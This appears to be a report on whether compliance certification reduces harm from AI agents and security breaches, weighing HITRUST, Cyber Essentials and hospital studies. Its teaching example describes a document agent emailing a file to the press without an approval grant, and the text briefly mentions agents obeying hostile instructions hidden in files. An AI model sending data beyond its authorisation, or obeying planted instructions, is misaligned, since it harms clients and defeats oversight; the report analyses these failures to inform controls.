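# Whether compliance-driven governance of AI agents reduces harm

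## How compliance is supposed to reduce harm

Compliance-driven governance manages risk through written requirements. An organisation adopts rules for what its people and machines must do, puts measures in place to meet them, keeps evidence that the measures work, and lets an outside assessor examine that evidence. Companies have governed information security this way for decades, and they increasingly govern AI agents the same way. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with limited human direction, using tools to do things such as send email or change files.

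Compliance is meant to reduce the number of people harmed. But several steps separate a certificate from the prevention of an incident, and any one of them can fail even when the others work.

### An agent that sends email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a simple example to explain its terms. A firm runs a document agent that is allowed to read one folder of files, summarise them and email documents to people outside the firm. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The internal policy behind this statement, P-7, requires a signed-in person to approve the specific recipient and file before the agent sends an attachment to an outside address. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example shows where things can go wrong but is not evidence of how often they do.

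A *control* is a measure meant to prevent, detect or repair a harmful event. The approval step is a control. A limit on which addresses the agent may write to would be another, but this firm has not set such a limit, even though the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer.

The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep an *audit log*, a time-ordered record of what a system or agent did. The agent writes its own log. The authorisation server, which issues permissions, records each approval as a "grant". The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records each delivery. When the firm's staff copy the grants and deliveries for March from those systems and give them to an auditor, the package is an *evidence export*. The broader term *audit artifact* covers anything shown to an auditor as evidence of a control, including the logs, the text of P-7,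 a screenshot of the approval setting, or a manager's signed review.

*Certification* is a formal statement by an assessor that an organisation or system meets a named standard. It provides *assurance*, which is justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, for someone who cannot check the claim directly. For example, a client whose papers are in the agent's folder cannot inspect the mail gateway and has to rely on somebody who did.

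### Four schemes

Demand for that kind of reliance grew with outsourcing. According to the *Trust Report 2026* (2026), the annual report of the American certification company HITRUST, assurance barely existed in the early days of computing, but by the 1990s businesses needed evidence that their partners and vendors ran their systems securely. Most of the outcome evidence considered below comes from four schemes, which differ considerably in what the assessor examines, though in all four the organisation being assessed pays for the assessment.

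Strictly speaking, **SOC 2** is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. Buyers treat it as a certificate, and this report includes it under "certification" unless the difference matters. It applies to service organisations, which are companies that run something for other companies, such as data centres and software providers. Customers usually ask for it during the sales process (Pierce, 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*). An independent firm of certified public accountants assesses the organisation against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The assessment always covers security, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional.

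The company's management describes the system and asserts in writing that its controls are sound. The accountants then test the controls and give an opinion on the assertion. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), they judge whether the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the company met its own service commitments. Management may leave its suppliers' controls out of the description, which is called a carve-out.

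A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one point in time. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically six or 12 months, as the audit firm Sensiba explains in *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*. For the document agent, a Type 1 opinion could rest on a well-designed approval step as it stood on 1 March, and only a Type 2 audit would test the emails the agent sent after that.

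**ISO/IEC 27001** is an international standard for information security management systems, which organisations use to assess their risks and to choose, monitor and improve their controls. According to ISO, which maintains the standard with the International Electrotechnical Commission, the 2022 edition lists 93 controls and certification is voluntary. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies may vouch for these certifiers, although accreditation is not compulsory. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, repeats a point from the rules for certifiers that their income comes from their clients, which is a potential threat to their impartiality.

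The certificate lasts three years. In each of the two years after the first audit, the auditor returns for a lighter review that tests only a sample of the controls, according to the audit firm Schellman. Each certificate also covers only a stated scope. The one that TÜV SÜD (2025) issued to DIN, the German standards institute, covers only the development, operation and support of certain digital platforms. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for certifiers, describes a certificate as assurance that the organisation has implemented a management system in line with its own policy and the standard. That can be true even if the organisation has a serious breach soon afterwards.

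**HITRUST** began in American health care and now certifies companies in many industries against its own catalogue of requirements. According to HITRUST's assessment handbook, an organisation chooses an assessor firm from those HITRUST has approved and pays for the whole process. The assessor tests and scores the controls, then HITRUST reviews the submission and issues the certificate. The review checks the assessor's work but does not retest the organisation. In one certification letter, HITRUST describes it as ensuring that the scores were consistent with the assessor's results. HITRUST offers three types of certification: the e1, the i1 and the r2. The e1 has 43 requirements and the i1 has 182, and both last a year. The r2 lasts two years, with an interim assessment partway through. Its requirements vary with the organisation's risks and averaged 387 in 2025.

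**Cyber Essentials** is the British government's minimum standard and by far the lightest of the four. The National Cyber Security Centre's page *Cyber Essentials* lists its five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. The applicant fills in a questionnaire, a senior person confirms that the answers are accurate, and an assessor marks them. According to *Cyber Essentials* from IASME, the company that runs the scheme, certification costs £320 to £600 plus tax, depending on the number of employees. The certificate lasts 12 months.

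At this basic level, the assessor reads the applicant's answers to a questionnaire. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical audit of a representative set of devices, all internet gateways and all servers with services open to the internet. Most applicants stop at the questionnaire. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates for the year to March 2025.

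### From requirement to fewer incidents

Different as they are, the schemes depend on the same sequence:

requirement → control in operation → audit artifact → auditor's opinion → change in incidents

The arrows follow the order of the paperwork, which differs a little from the order of cause and effect. Only the control acts on incidents directly. The artifact and the opinion help by affecting the control. For example, a firm that expects an auditor to ask for approval records has a reason to keep the approval step switched on. They may also help through the market, if buyers use certificates to tell careful suppliers from careless ones. There is some sign that buyers do. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the British technology ministry commissioned from a research firm, found that 61% of the scheme's users said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier.

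The early links hold for an email in Zhao's case. On 4 March the authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that an employee had approved a particular file for a particular recipient. The agent logged the send at 10:02:14 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and a matching hash (a fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file does). These three records, each written separately, show that the email met P-7.

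Two days later, the requirement was still in force, but the control was not working. The agent emailed an attachment to a press address after somebody's account registered a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The authorisation server held no grant for the email, but the gateway delivered it because nothing there checked for a grant before letting mail out. Zhao lists adding this check among the repairs. The firm had assumed that P-7 would block such emails, when it was only a rule the firm could apply to its records afterwards.

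Controls and their artifacts don't always occur together. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour disappeared in a storage migration. A person may well have approved the email properly, but no surviving record can show it, so Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" rather than "violation". For the press email, the chat window logged a confirmation with a name and a time, which looks very much like an approval on a printed page. An auditor who accepted it would have an artifact without a control behind it.

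An auditor can reach a mistaken opinion even from good artifacts. Suppose the agent sent 400 attachments to outside addresses in March, all properly approved except the one to the press, and the auditor draws 25 of them at random. The chance that the sample misses the unapproved email is 375 in 400, or about 94%. If it does, the auditor will honestly report no exceptions. The audit may still have been done properly, because reasonable assurance is about whether a control generally works. But that one email may have caused all the harm, and the firm's public claim was about every email.

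Even a correct audit opinion may not lead to fewer incidents. Suppose the approval step works perfectly and the auditor correctly reports that it does. An employee with forty approvals waiting could still click through them and send a client's confidential file to the wrong person with a valid grant attached. As Zhao observes, neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the approver understood. P-7 also does not cover emails without attachments, so the agent could paste the same confidential text into the body of a message without breaking any rule.

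A firm can also violate a policy or fail an audit without causing harm. The press email violated the policy, but the employee may have wanted the newspaper to have that file, in which case nobody was hurt. And if certified firms have fewer incidents, they may have been more careful to begin with (a *selection effect*). The DSIT evaluation gives some reason to take this seriously, since certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway.

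### What compliance is for

An organisation may want compliance for several reasons, including to reduce incidents. An approval step that blocks unapproved mail prevents harm. A delivery log that somebody reads helps the firm detect harm. The firm can learn that a file went to the press and warn the client, but only after the file has been sent. A record of who approved what helps to assign responsibility, at least within the firm. Zhao treats legal responsibility as a separate judgment that the records do not settle. An organisation may also want a compliance certificate because it helps to win contracts.

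Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a company could keep flawless records of who approved each of a thousand damaging emails. Those records would help it hold people to account, but they would not make its clients any safer.

For many organisations, the commercial purpose comes first. The DSIT evaluation surveyed current and former holders of Cyber Essentials and received 606 responses. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it. A third of all the contracts these organisations had signed in the previous year required the certificate, and 69% believed it had made them more competitive. When asked about using the scheme to manage risk from suppliers, 8% had noticed a reduction in cyber incidents, and 57% found it too difficult to gauge. The certificate may still protect organisations,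 but growth in certificates or satisfaction among holders is only evidence about its commercial value until somebody links it to incidents.

### What counts as harm

Harm means a loss that somebody suffers, such as leaked confidential information, lost money, destroyed files, a service outage, deception or injury. A policy violation, a missing log or a failed audit is not itself a harm, though any of them may be a warning of one.

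Researchers and certifiers mostly measure something narrower, data breaches, because breaches leave a record. American health-care organisations must report breaches of patient information to the federal health department, which publishes those that affect 500 or more people. HITRUST counts 710 published in 2025, affecting about 61.6 million people. HITRUST can publish a breach rate for its certified customers only because it requires them by contract to report breaches, has assessors ask about breaches at the one-year mark of an r2 certification, and checks public sources for any that customers did not report.

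The number of reported breaches is a rough measure even for ordinary information security. HITRUST acknowledges that no central register of breaches exists. An organisation can only report the breaches it notices, so better detection can make a security programme look worse. A simple count also gives a stolen mailing list the same weight as stolen medical records.

The fit is even looser for agents. Some agent harms are data breaches, and the press email would be one if the attachment held clients' personal details and nobody had authorised its release. But breach portals don't record cases where an agent pays the wrong invoice, deletes the wrong folder or gives a customer false advice. Cyber Essentials is also aimed at intruders from the internet, whereas an agent can do damage with access that its owner gave it. The document agent can send a client's file to a newspaper without a stolen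 password, because it has an account, a mail tool and no limit on whom it may write to. Of the five Cyber Essentials controls, only user access control is very relevant to that email.

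## Breach rates of certified organisations and what they are compared with

If certification reduces harm, certified organisations should suffer fewer breaches than similar uncertified ones. Certifiers and the British government publish figures that seem to show a very large difference. How much of that difference is due to certification depends on which organisations are in the comparison group and what counts as a breach.

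### HITRUST's 99.62%

HITRUST reports that 0.38% of the environments it had certified reported a breach in 2025. It compares this with four surveys in which between 40% and 47% of companies had suffered one, and suggests that this kind of assurance "materially reduces the likelihood of a breach". Taken at face value, the comparison would mean that certified environments are about a hundred times less likely to be breached.

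HITRUST deserves some credit for checking for breaches, but two of its three channels, contractual notice and the interim assessment of an r2 certificate, depend on what the customer knows and discloses. At the interim assessment, according to the HITRUST handbook, the assessor asks management whether the certified environment has had any breach that the law required it to report to a federal or state agency. Management can truthfully answer no if it never noticed the breach or if the breach fell below the legal threshold for reporting. The one-year e1 and i1 certificates, about a third of those active, have no interim assessment. Their holders must disclose a breach if they apply again, but a company that lets its certificate lapse skips this check. The third channel, public sources, helps with large breaches, though a breach notice usually names the company and not the particular system.

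The true rate could be above 0.38% because of underreporting, but it is unlikely to be a hundred times higher. Underreporting is also not the main problem with the comparison.

The main problem with the comparison is that HITRUST counts systems, while the surveys count companies. In an FAQ on security events, HITRUST explains that it certifies specific "in scope" systems, not companies, and that many customers hold several certificates for different business units or platforms. A company counts as breached if any of its systems is breached. If a company runs 50 systems, each with an independent 0.38% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.9962^50, or about 17%.

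The American health insurer Anthem, for example, held a HITRUST certificate when attackers took people's data in a 2015 breach. HITRUST later said that the breach did not touch any system within the certificate's scope. Under HITRUST's current counting method, Anthem's certified environment would have been breach-free that year, but in a survey, Anthem would have counted as a company that had a breach.

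The scope of certification is harder to judge from outside for Change Healthcare, which handles claims and payments for much of the American health system. Change Healthcare's *Accreditations & Certifications* describes a two-year HITRUST certification covering its enterprise infrastructure, its own data centres and its cloud platform. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025), the 2024 cyberattack disrupted providers' revenue nationwide, exposed sensitive data and forced staff in care settings to work around the missing systems by hand. The description of the certificate does not show whether it covered the system the attackers entered. If it did, the attack would add only one environment to HITRUST's count, regardless of how many hospitals and patients were affected; if it did not, the attack would add none.

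The choice of unit matters even more for AI agents. In the earlier example, the document agent sent 400 attachments in a month, one of them without approval. A certifier could truthfully publish that 99.75% of the agent's emails complied with the policy that month, or that 100% of the firm's agents broke it, since the firm has only one agent.

The surveys also differ in the events, companies and time periods they cover. The British survey, which found 43%, asked businesses about any "breach or attack" in the previous 12 months, so a business could answer yes because of a phishing email that nobody fell for. The KPMG survey covered only companies with revenue above $1 billion. HITRUST quotes the other two, from Talker Research and Munich Re, without a time period, so they might include companies whose only breach was ten years ago.

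HITRUST also points to improvement over time, with the share of environments that reported no breach rising from 99.36% in 2022 and 2023 to 99.41% in 2024 and 99.62% in 2025. This rise may only reflect how HITRUST counted. Its FAQ gave a single figure, 0.64%, for environments that reported breaches "in 2022 and 2023". If that figure covered both years together, the yearly breach rate was nearer 0.3% and has not fallen steadily since. The change from 2024 to 2025 means that about two fewer environments per thousand reported a breach.

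HITRUST now offers an AI security certification, which adds as many as 44 requirements to an assessment. Its chief executive presents the certification as an extension of the "same proven methodology" that reduced risk elsewhere. But the 99.62% figure covers certified environments of every kind, so it is weak evidence about those that run AI agents.

### Looking for a fairer base rate

A fairer comparison would count similar events in both groups. The federal breach portal gives one possible numerator, the 710 large health-care breaches published in 2025. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* defines a breach, roughly, as an impermissible use or disclosure that compromises the security or privacy of patient information. That definition is much closer than "breach or attack" to what HITRUST's assessors ask about, because it excludes failed attacks.

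The denominator is every organisation that could have appeared on the portal. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers health-care providers, insurers and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. The two rates would be equal if HIPAA covered about 187,000 organisations (710 divided by 0.0038). If it covers more than that, the average one was less likely to appear on the portal in 2025 than a HITRUST environment was to report a breach.

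The law almost certainly covers more organisations, since it applies to nearly every medical practice, dentist, pharmacy, hospital and health insurer in the country, even before counting contractors. For illustration, the rate would be 0.14% with 500,000 organisations and 0.07% with a million.

This does not mean that HITRUST certification makes breaches more likely. Most organisations covered by HIPAA are small, and a two-dentist practice holds fewer records than a company that processes claims for thousands of practices. The portal also leaves out smaller breaches. Only about a quarter of HITRUST's certificates are in health care, so its 0.38% mostly describes other industries. These differences probably make the portal's rate too low to be a fair comparison for a typical HITRUST customer. But the 40% is much too high, and the certified group looks far safer when compared with that figure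 and somewhat less safe when compared with the portal's rate.

The American health department faced a similar gap when it proposed stricter security rules in the Federal Register (2025). The rules would require every regulated organisation to carry out a compliance audit, among other things, and would cost about $9 billion in the first year. The department calculated that they would pay for themselves if they reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. It did not forecast how many breaches the rules would prevent, so the calculation gives no reason to think they would achieve that reduction.

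Insurance claims provide another base rate, this one for whole companies. The cyber insurer Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries (Coalition, 2026). Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition's claims frequency, roughly the number of claims per hundred policies in a year, was 1.54% in 2025. It was 1.21% for businesses with revenue below $25 million and 5.72% for those above $100 million.

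Many of these claims would not count as breaches under HITRUST's definition. Fraudulent transfers of money made up 27% of claims, and compromised business email another 31%. Ransomware claims had a frequency of 0.32%. The attackers also stole data in 70% of those, so the frequency of ransomware claims with data theft was about 0.22%.

| What is counted | Who is counted | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
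| Any breach or attack, British survey quoted by HITRUST | Whole businesses | 43% |
| Any cyber claim, Risk & Insurance | Insured businesses, revenue over $100 million | 5.72% |
| Any cyber claim, Risk & Insurance | All insured businesses | 1.54% |
| Breach known to HITRUST | Certified environments | 0.38% |
| Ransomware claim, Risk & Insurance | All insured businesses | 0.32% |
| Published breach affecting 500 or more people | HIPAA organisations, if there are 500,000 | 0.14% |

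Insurance claims also have gaps. A company may not claim for a loss smaller than its excess, and insured companies may be safer than others because insurers can turn away applicants with poor security. But claims may include some agent harms that breach portals miss, such as a payment to a fraudster, if the policy covers them.

Compared with these rates, 0.38% is low for a large company. But HITRUST certifies individual systems, and 0.38% is not obviously low for one system inside that company.

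### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The British evidence avoids several of these problems. DSIT's evaluation repeats a finding from the National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 annual review that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate.

This comparison is much better than HITRUST's because both groups have the same policy. Both consist of organisations, not systems. The policy covers the same events under the same conditions, and both groups have the same financial reason to report a loss. If the certified group still makes far fewer claims, the cause must be either the certificate or some other difference between the two groups of customers.

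The figure had grown by October 2024, when Clark, speaking as cyber security minister, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make a claim, and that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security. The NCSC has since repeated the 92% in its brochure, once as a lower likelihood of claiming and once as fewer claims. These are not quite the same, because one organisation can claim several times.

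Neither the speech nor the brochure gives the number of policies, the number of claims, the dates or any adjustment for size or industry. The rise from 80% to 92% fewer claims is larger than it looks, because it means certified organisations went from making a fifth as many claims as the others to making about a twelfth. But that change could rest on very few claims. At Coalition's overall rate, a thousand uncertified policyholders would make about 15 claims a year, while a thousand certified ones would make three at 80% fewer and one at 92% fewer. If the certified group is much larger than a thousand, the change is probably real, but outsiders can't tell without the counts.

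Size could account for part of the gap. Coalition's small customers claim about 79% less often than its large ones, a figure that does not take certification into account. At those rates, an insurer whose certified customers were all small and whose other customers were all large would find a gap of nearly 80% even if the certificate did nothing. No real insurer's customers divide so neatly, and even then size alone could not produce the 92% gap. Size could also hide some of the certificate's benefit. Medium and large organisations hold 30% of basic Cyber Essentials certificates, according to the NCSC, and they make up a far smaller share of British businesses. If the certified policyholders are larger than the others, the raw comparison understates the benefit.

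In DSIT's surveys, Cyber Essentials users rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held the certificate. About three quarters of users had taken precautions beyond the scheme's five controls, while 72% of the never-certified organisations used no other security scheme or standard. An organisation that worries about attacks, buys extra protection and also gets certified will probably make fewer claims, but the certificate may have contributed little. Some of the concern may come from certification itself, since users said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. A survey taken after certification cannot show how much of the concern existed before it.

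How organisations get their insurance may also affect how many claims they make. Cyber Essentials comes with a cyber liability policy at no extra cost, but it is unclear from the published statements whether this is the policy in the comparison. If it is, the certified group includes organisations that did not seek insurance and may forget they have it, while the others chose to buy it, perhaps because they expected trouble. Certified organisations would then make fewer claims even if both groups had the same number of incidents.

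Only 1.1% of applicants fail Cyber Essentials, so assessors turn away very few organisations with weak security. Either weak organisations don't apply, which is a selection effect, or they fix their weaknesses in order to pass, which is the purpose of the scheme. Some clearly do fix them, since users told DSIT's interviewers that certification had exposed gaps that the controls then helped to close.

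Selection may not explain the whole difference. Of the surveyed holders, 35% first got certified mainly for government contracts, which had little to do with how careful they were. If their claims were also far below those of similar uncertified organisations, the case for the certificate would be much stronger, but the published insurance figures do not report this group separately.

St James's Place, a large British pensions and life company, offers a rough version of that test. It asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and its head of cyber security reports in the NCSC brochure that incidents fell by around 80%. Because the company asked the whole network, the result depends less on which businesses would have volunteered. But the before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the company may have made other security improvements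 at the same time. The result is also evidence about the audited Plus level, not the basic certificate.

The Cyber Essentials figures are decent evidence that certified organisations make fewer claims, and some evidence that the controls help. A simulation of the five controls, discussed later, makes a real effect plausible. But a newly certified business should not expect its risk to fall by 92%, because that figure also reflects other differences between certified and uncertified organisations.

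### "None of the breached companies was certified"

Sellers of certification sometimes start with famous breaches and check whether the victims held a certificate. PECB, which sells training and certification for ISO/IEC 27001, looked at a set of companies with large data breaches and found that none was certified at the time. It concluded that more companies should get certified.

The argument is weak if certificates are rare, because a small set of breached companies would then probably include no certificate holder even if certification had no effect. If a share *p* of companies hold a certificate and certification has no effect on breaches, the chance that *n* breached companies include no certificate holder is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1% certified and ten breached companies, that is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If certification prevented every breach at certified companies, the chance would be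 100%, so PECB's finding is only about 1.1 times as likely in that case as it is if certification is useless. With 1% certified, the set would need about 300 breached companies, and no certificate holder among them, before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

The 1% is an assumption, but a reasonable one for the period. About 24,000 companies worldwide were certified in 2014, according to PECB's own figures. The United States had 814 certificates that year and 1,445 in 2015, according to IT Governance, another company in the certification business. That is far below 1% of all American businesses, but headline breaches mostly happen to large companies, which are more likely to be certified. If 20,000 American companies were big enough to make the news, and each of the 814 certificates belonged to a different one of them, about 4% would be certified. The chance that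 none of ten breached companies held a certificate would then be about 66%, or 47% with the 2015 number.

In early 2024, about 31,000 of more than five million eligible British organisations, or about 0.6%, held Cyber Essentials certification, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. If certification made no difference to the chance of a breach, a random sample of ten breached organisations would include no certificate holder about 94% of the time.

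HITRUST makes the same argument with a larger sample. It checked the 50 biggest breaches on the federal portal in 2025 and found that none occurred in an environment it had certified. A sample of 50 is better than PECB's ten, but if certified environments made up 1% of the places where such a breach could happen, chance alone would produce this result about 60% of the time. The result would be surprising only if their share were about 6% or more. It may be that high among the largest health-care companies, which would make this better evidence than PECB's. Counting only breaches in certified environments also excludes any breach like Anthem's, where the company had a certificate but the attackers got in somewhere else.

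PECB writes that the breached companies either had not implemented the standard or had not implemented it properly. This explanation makes its claim hard to disprove, because any breach at a certified company could be blamed on improper implementation instead of counting against certification.

*A meta-analytical evaluation of ISO 27001's control domains* (Pandey, 2025), a Finnish bachelor's thesis, compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the parts of the standard most relevant to preventing such breaches, which is useful for deciding which controls to strengthen first. But every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the sample cannot give a breach rate for either group. Adding more famous cases would not fix this, because calculating a breach rate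 also requires counting the certified and uncertified organisations that had no breach.

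## Studies that separate the effect of compliance from who complies

Even a complete count of breaches among certified and uncertified organisations would not show the effect of certification, because organisations choose their level of security partly in response to attacks they have suffered or expect. Security that works can therefore look useless or even harmful. Several studies have tried to avoid this problem. They cover hospitals, ordinary businesses and factories, not AI agents, but they are the best evidence on whether compliance itself changes the number of incidents.

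### Why more security can go with more breaches

Organisations often buy security after an attack. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) measured how much more they buy. The researchers matched each of 102 American organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with another in the same narrow industry that had a similar number of employees and no known attack. They used a commercial database to count how many of 12 categories of security product, such as firewalls and antivirus software, each organisation had before and after the attacks.

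| Average number of categories | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked organisations | 1.87 | 4.31 | +2.44 |
| Matched organisations | 2.01 | 3.59 | +1.58 |

The attacked organisations and the others started with about the same number of kinds of security product. By 2022 the attacked organisations had more, but the gap opened only after the attacks. Someone with only the 2022 data would miss this and might conclude that the products did nothing, or even that they attracted attackers.

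The attacked organisations added 2.44 categories, while the matched ones, which were not attacked, added 1.58. The difference, 0.86, is the estimated number of categories an organisation adds because of an attack. This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend that affects both, such as general growth in security spending. It assumes that without the attacks, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

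The targets attackers prefer also tend to have more security. A large company with a busy website has more to steal and a bigger security budget. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed a government survey of Israeli firms. More than 80% of the large, high-revenue firms in risky industries with a significant internet presence had dealt with an attack in the past year, compared with 20% of small, low-revenue firms with little internet presence. Large firms also had more security controls, so firms with more controls would be more likely to report an attack in this survey even if the controls had no effect.

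Both of these biases make security look worse than it is, but the selection effect discussed earlier makes certificates look better, because careful organisations choose to get certified. A raw comparison can therefore be wrong in either direction, and it is hard to guess which.

### Hospitals that attested to "meaningful use"

The American government has paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital had to attest that it made "meaningful use" of them, which included protecting patients' data. Hospitals made this statement themselves, so the scheme is more like the basic level of Cyber Essentials than a SOC 2 audit.

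Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared hospitals that attested to the first stage of these standards with hospitals that did not. They used a form of matching based on *propensity scores*. The researcher estimates from each hospital's characteristics how likely it was to attest, then compares attesting hospitals with others that had been about equally likely to do so. Kwon and Johnson combined this with difference-in-differences to see how breaches changed in the two groups. The results depended on the type of breach:

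| Type of breach | Shortly after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External | Fewer | No further improvement the next year |
| Internal, accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal, malicious | No link | No link |

The fall in external breaches is some of the best evidence that a scheme like certification can reduce breaches. The timing would make sense if hospitals made one round of improvements to qualify and then stopped. A scheme with the same requirements every year may produce most of its benefit in the first year.

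The early rise in accidental breaches has at least two possible explanations. Staff may have made more mistakes while learning to use new systems, which would be a real harm. Or hospitals may have started to notice mistakes they used to miss, which would be an improvement.

The internal breaches are more relevant to AI agents, since the document agent emailed the press without any intruder's involvement. If agents follow the same pattern as the hospitals, a firm that adopts a compliance scheme for them should expect more reported mistakes at first and fewer later. An agent can also follow hostile instructions hidden in a file it reads. That is closer to a breach by a malicious insider, and attestation had no apparent effect on those.

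Matching only accounts for characteristics the researcher can measure. Difference-in-differences helps with unmeasured ones, as long as they stay the same. If a hospital hired a better head of security the same year it attested, the estimated effect of attestation would include whatever the new head achieved. Attestation also coincided with the use of electronic records, so some of the change in breaches may be due to the record systems rather than the security requirements.

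### Compliance may help beginners most

An earlier study, Kwon and Johnson's *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), used data from 243 hospitals to estimate both the effect of compliance on breaches and the effect of breaches on compliance. It estimated the two effects together to avoid mistaking the second for the first.

The relationship between compliance and actual security depended on how mature a hospital's security operations were. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature operations, where breaches did not affect compliance. In hospitals with mature operations, compliance did not affect actual security, but breaches made compliance worse. Kwon and Johnson took this to mean that mature hospitals care more about security itself, while immature ones do what the rules require.

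One plausible explanation is that compliance sets a minimum, so hospitals below it have to improve, while those already above it mostly document what they were already doing. This would also explain why studies of different organisations disagree about whether compliance works.

One weakness of the study is that it measured *perceived* compliance. *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011), an early paper on the same question, used survey answers from senior IT managers. A manager who has just dealt with a breach may rate the hospital's compliance lower even though its practices haven't changed. That could explain the finding that breaches made compliance worse in mature hospitals. With only 243 hospitals divided into two groups, the study could also easily have missed a small benefit for the mature ones.

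A study of ISO/IEC 27001 found a similar pattern in a different industry. Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard, a Norwegian security researcher, examined whether certification improved the technical security of the companies that run Norway's electricity grids. According to Toftegaard's university page at NTNU, the analysis predicted a significant positive effect for small grid operators, was inconclusive for medium-sized ones and indicated a negative effect for large ones.

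The small operators probably had the most room to improve. The negative result for large operators is harder to explain. Certification might take skilled staff away from technical work, but Norway has few large grid operators, so the result could also be due to chance. Toftegaard's analysis measured technical security rather than incidents.

If compliance helps beginners most, it may help more with AI agents than with ordinary security, because few firms have run agents for long. Even a bank with an excellent security team may have no settled way to decide what an agent is allowed to do. A written standard could help that bank as it helped the hospitals with immature security, but only if it requires the right things. The hospitals benefited from security practices that other organisations had tested for years, while people writing requirements for agents have much less experience to draw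 on.

### Symbolic and substantive adopters

Two organisations can buy the same security product and get very different results. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues tried to show this with data on American hospitals. They proposed that some hospitals adopt technology *symbolically*, for appearance or to satisfy a rule, while others adopt it *substantively*, making it part of how staff do their jobs.

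The data ran from 2005 to 2013 and covered about 80% of the country's hospitals, with 3,998 in the first year and 5,882 in the last. Angst and colleagues found 938 breaches in public sources. They measured each hospital's security by counting how many technologies it had in use from a list that included antivirus software, firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners.

No database records whether a hospital's adoption is symbolic, so Angst and colleagues inferred it from the breaches. They used a growth mixture model, which assumes that hospitals belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own path of breach risk over time. The model estimates these paths and each hospital's probability of belonging to each group. With two groups, the risk in one rose steeply throughout the period, while the risk in the other rose from 2005 to 2006 and then stayed roughly flat. The predicted chance of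 a breach in 2013 was 38 percentage points higher in the first group. Angst and colleagues called the first group symbolic and the second substantive.

They then checked which kinds of hospital were in each group. They had predicted, from theories about how organisations respond to outside pressure, that symbolic adopters would be older, smaller, for-profit, religious, part of smaller hospital chains and slower to take up new technology. All of these predictions held. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but these were more likely to be in the substantive group.

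This is weaker evidence about symbolic adoption than it may seem. The model put hospitals in the "symbolic" group because their breach risk rose, so the group's higher number of breaches follows from how the model formed it. Nobody checked whether staff used the technology. The label is based on the group having characteristics that theory associates with symbolic adoption, but small, old hospitals might have more breaches for other reasons, such as outdated computers or too little money to hire security staff.

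The symbolic group must also be small. About 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013. If hospitals in the symbolic group had at least a 38% chance of a breach, they could make up no more than about 5% of all hospitals, because at that size they would already account for nearly all the breaches that year. The study therefore describes a few hospitals with severe and growing problems, and does not suggest that a large share of hospitals only pretend to have security.

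The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches may have affected which hospitals ended up in the symbolic group. They counted a chain's breach once for every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals share patient records within their chain. One breach could therefore count as dozens. For 2005 to 2010 this gave 515 breaches, while an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson, using the same databases, found 234 hospitals with a breach. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37 in 2007, which seems more likely to reflect breaches at a few large chains than a sudden change in hospital security. For-profit hospitals had over 80 times the odds of being in the symbolic group, other things equal. A ratio that large could arise if a few for-profit chains made up most of the group.

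The study's result on security technology depends less on the labels. Across all hospitals, those with more technologies had more breaches. In Angst and colleagues' separate analyses of the groups, this link grew stronger over time among symbolic adopters and showed no statistically reliable change among substantive ones. More technology did not reliably go with fewer breaches in either group. Angst and colleagues describe security investment as effective for the substantive group, but their results show only that its breach risk stopped rising.

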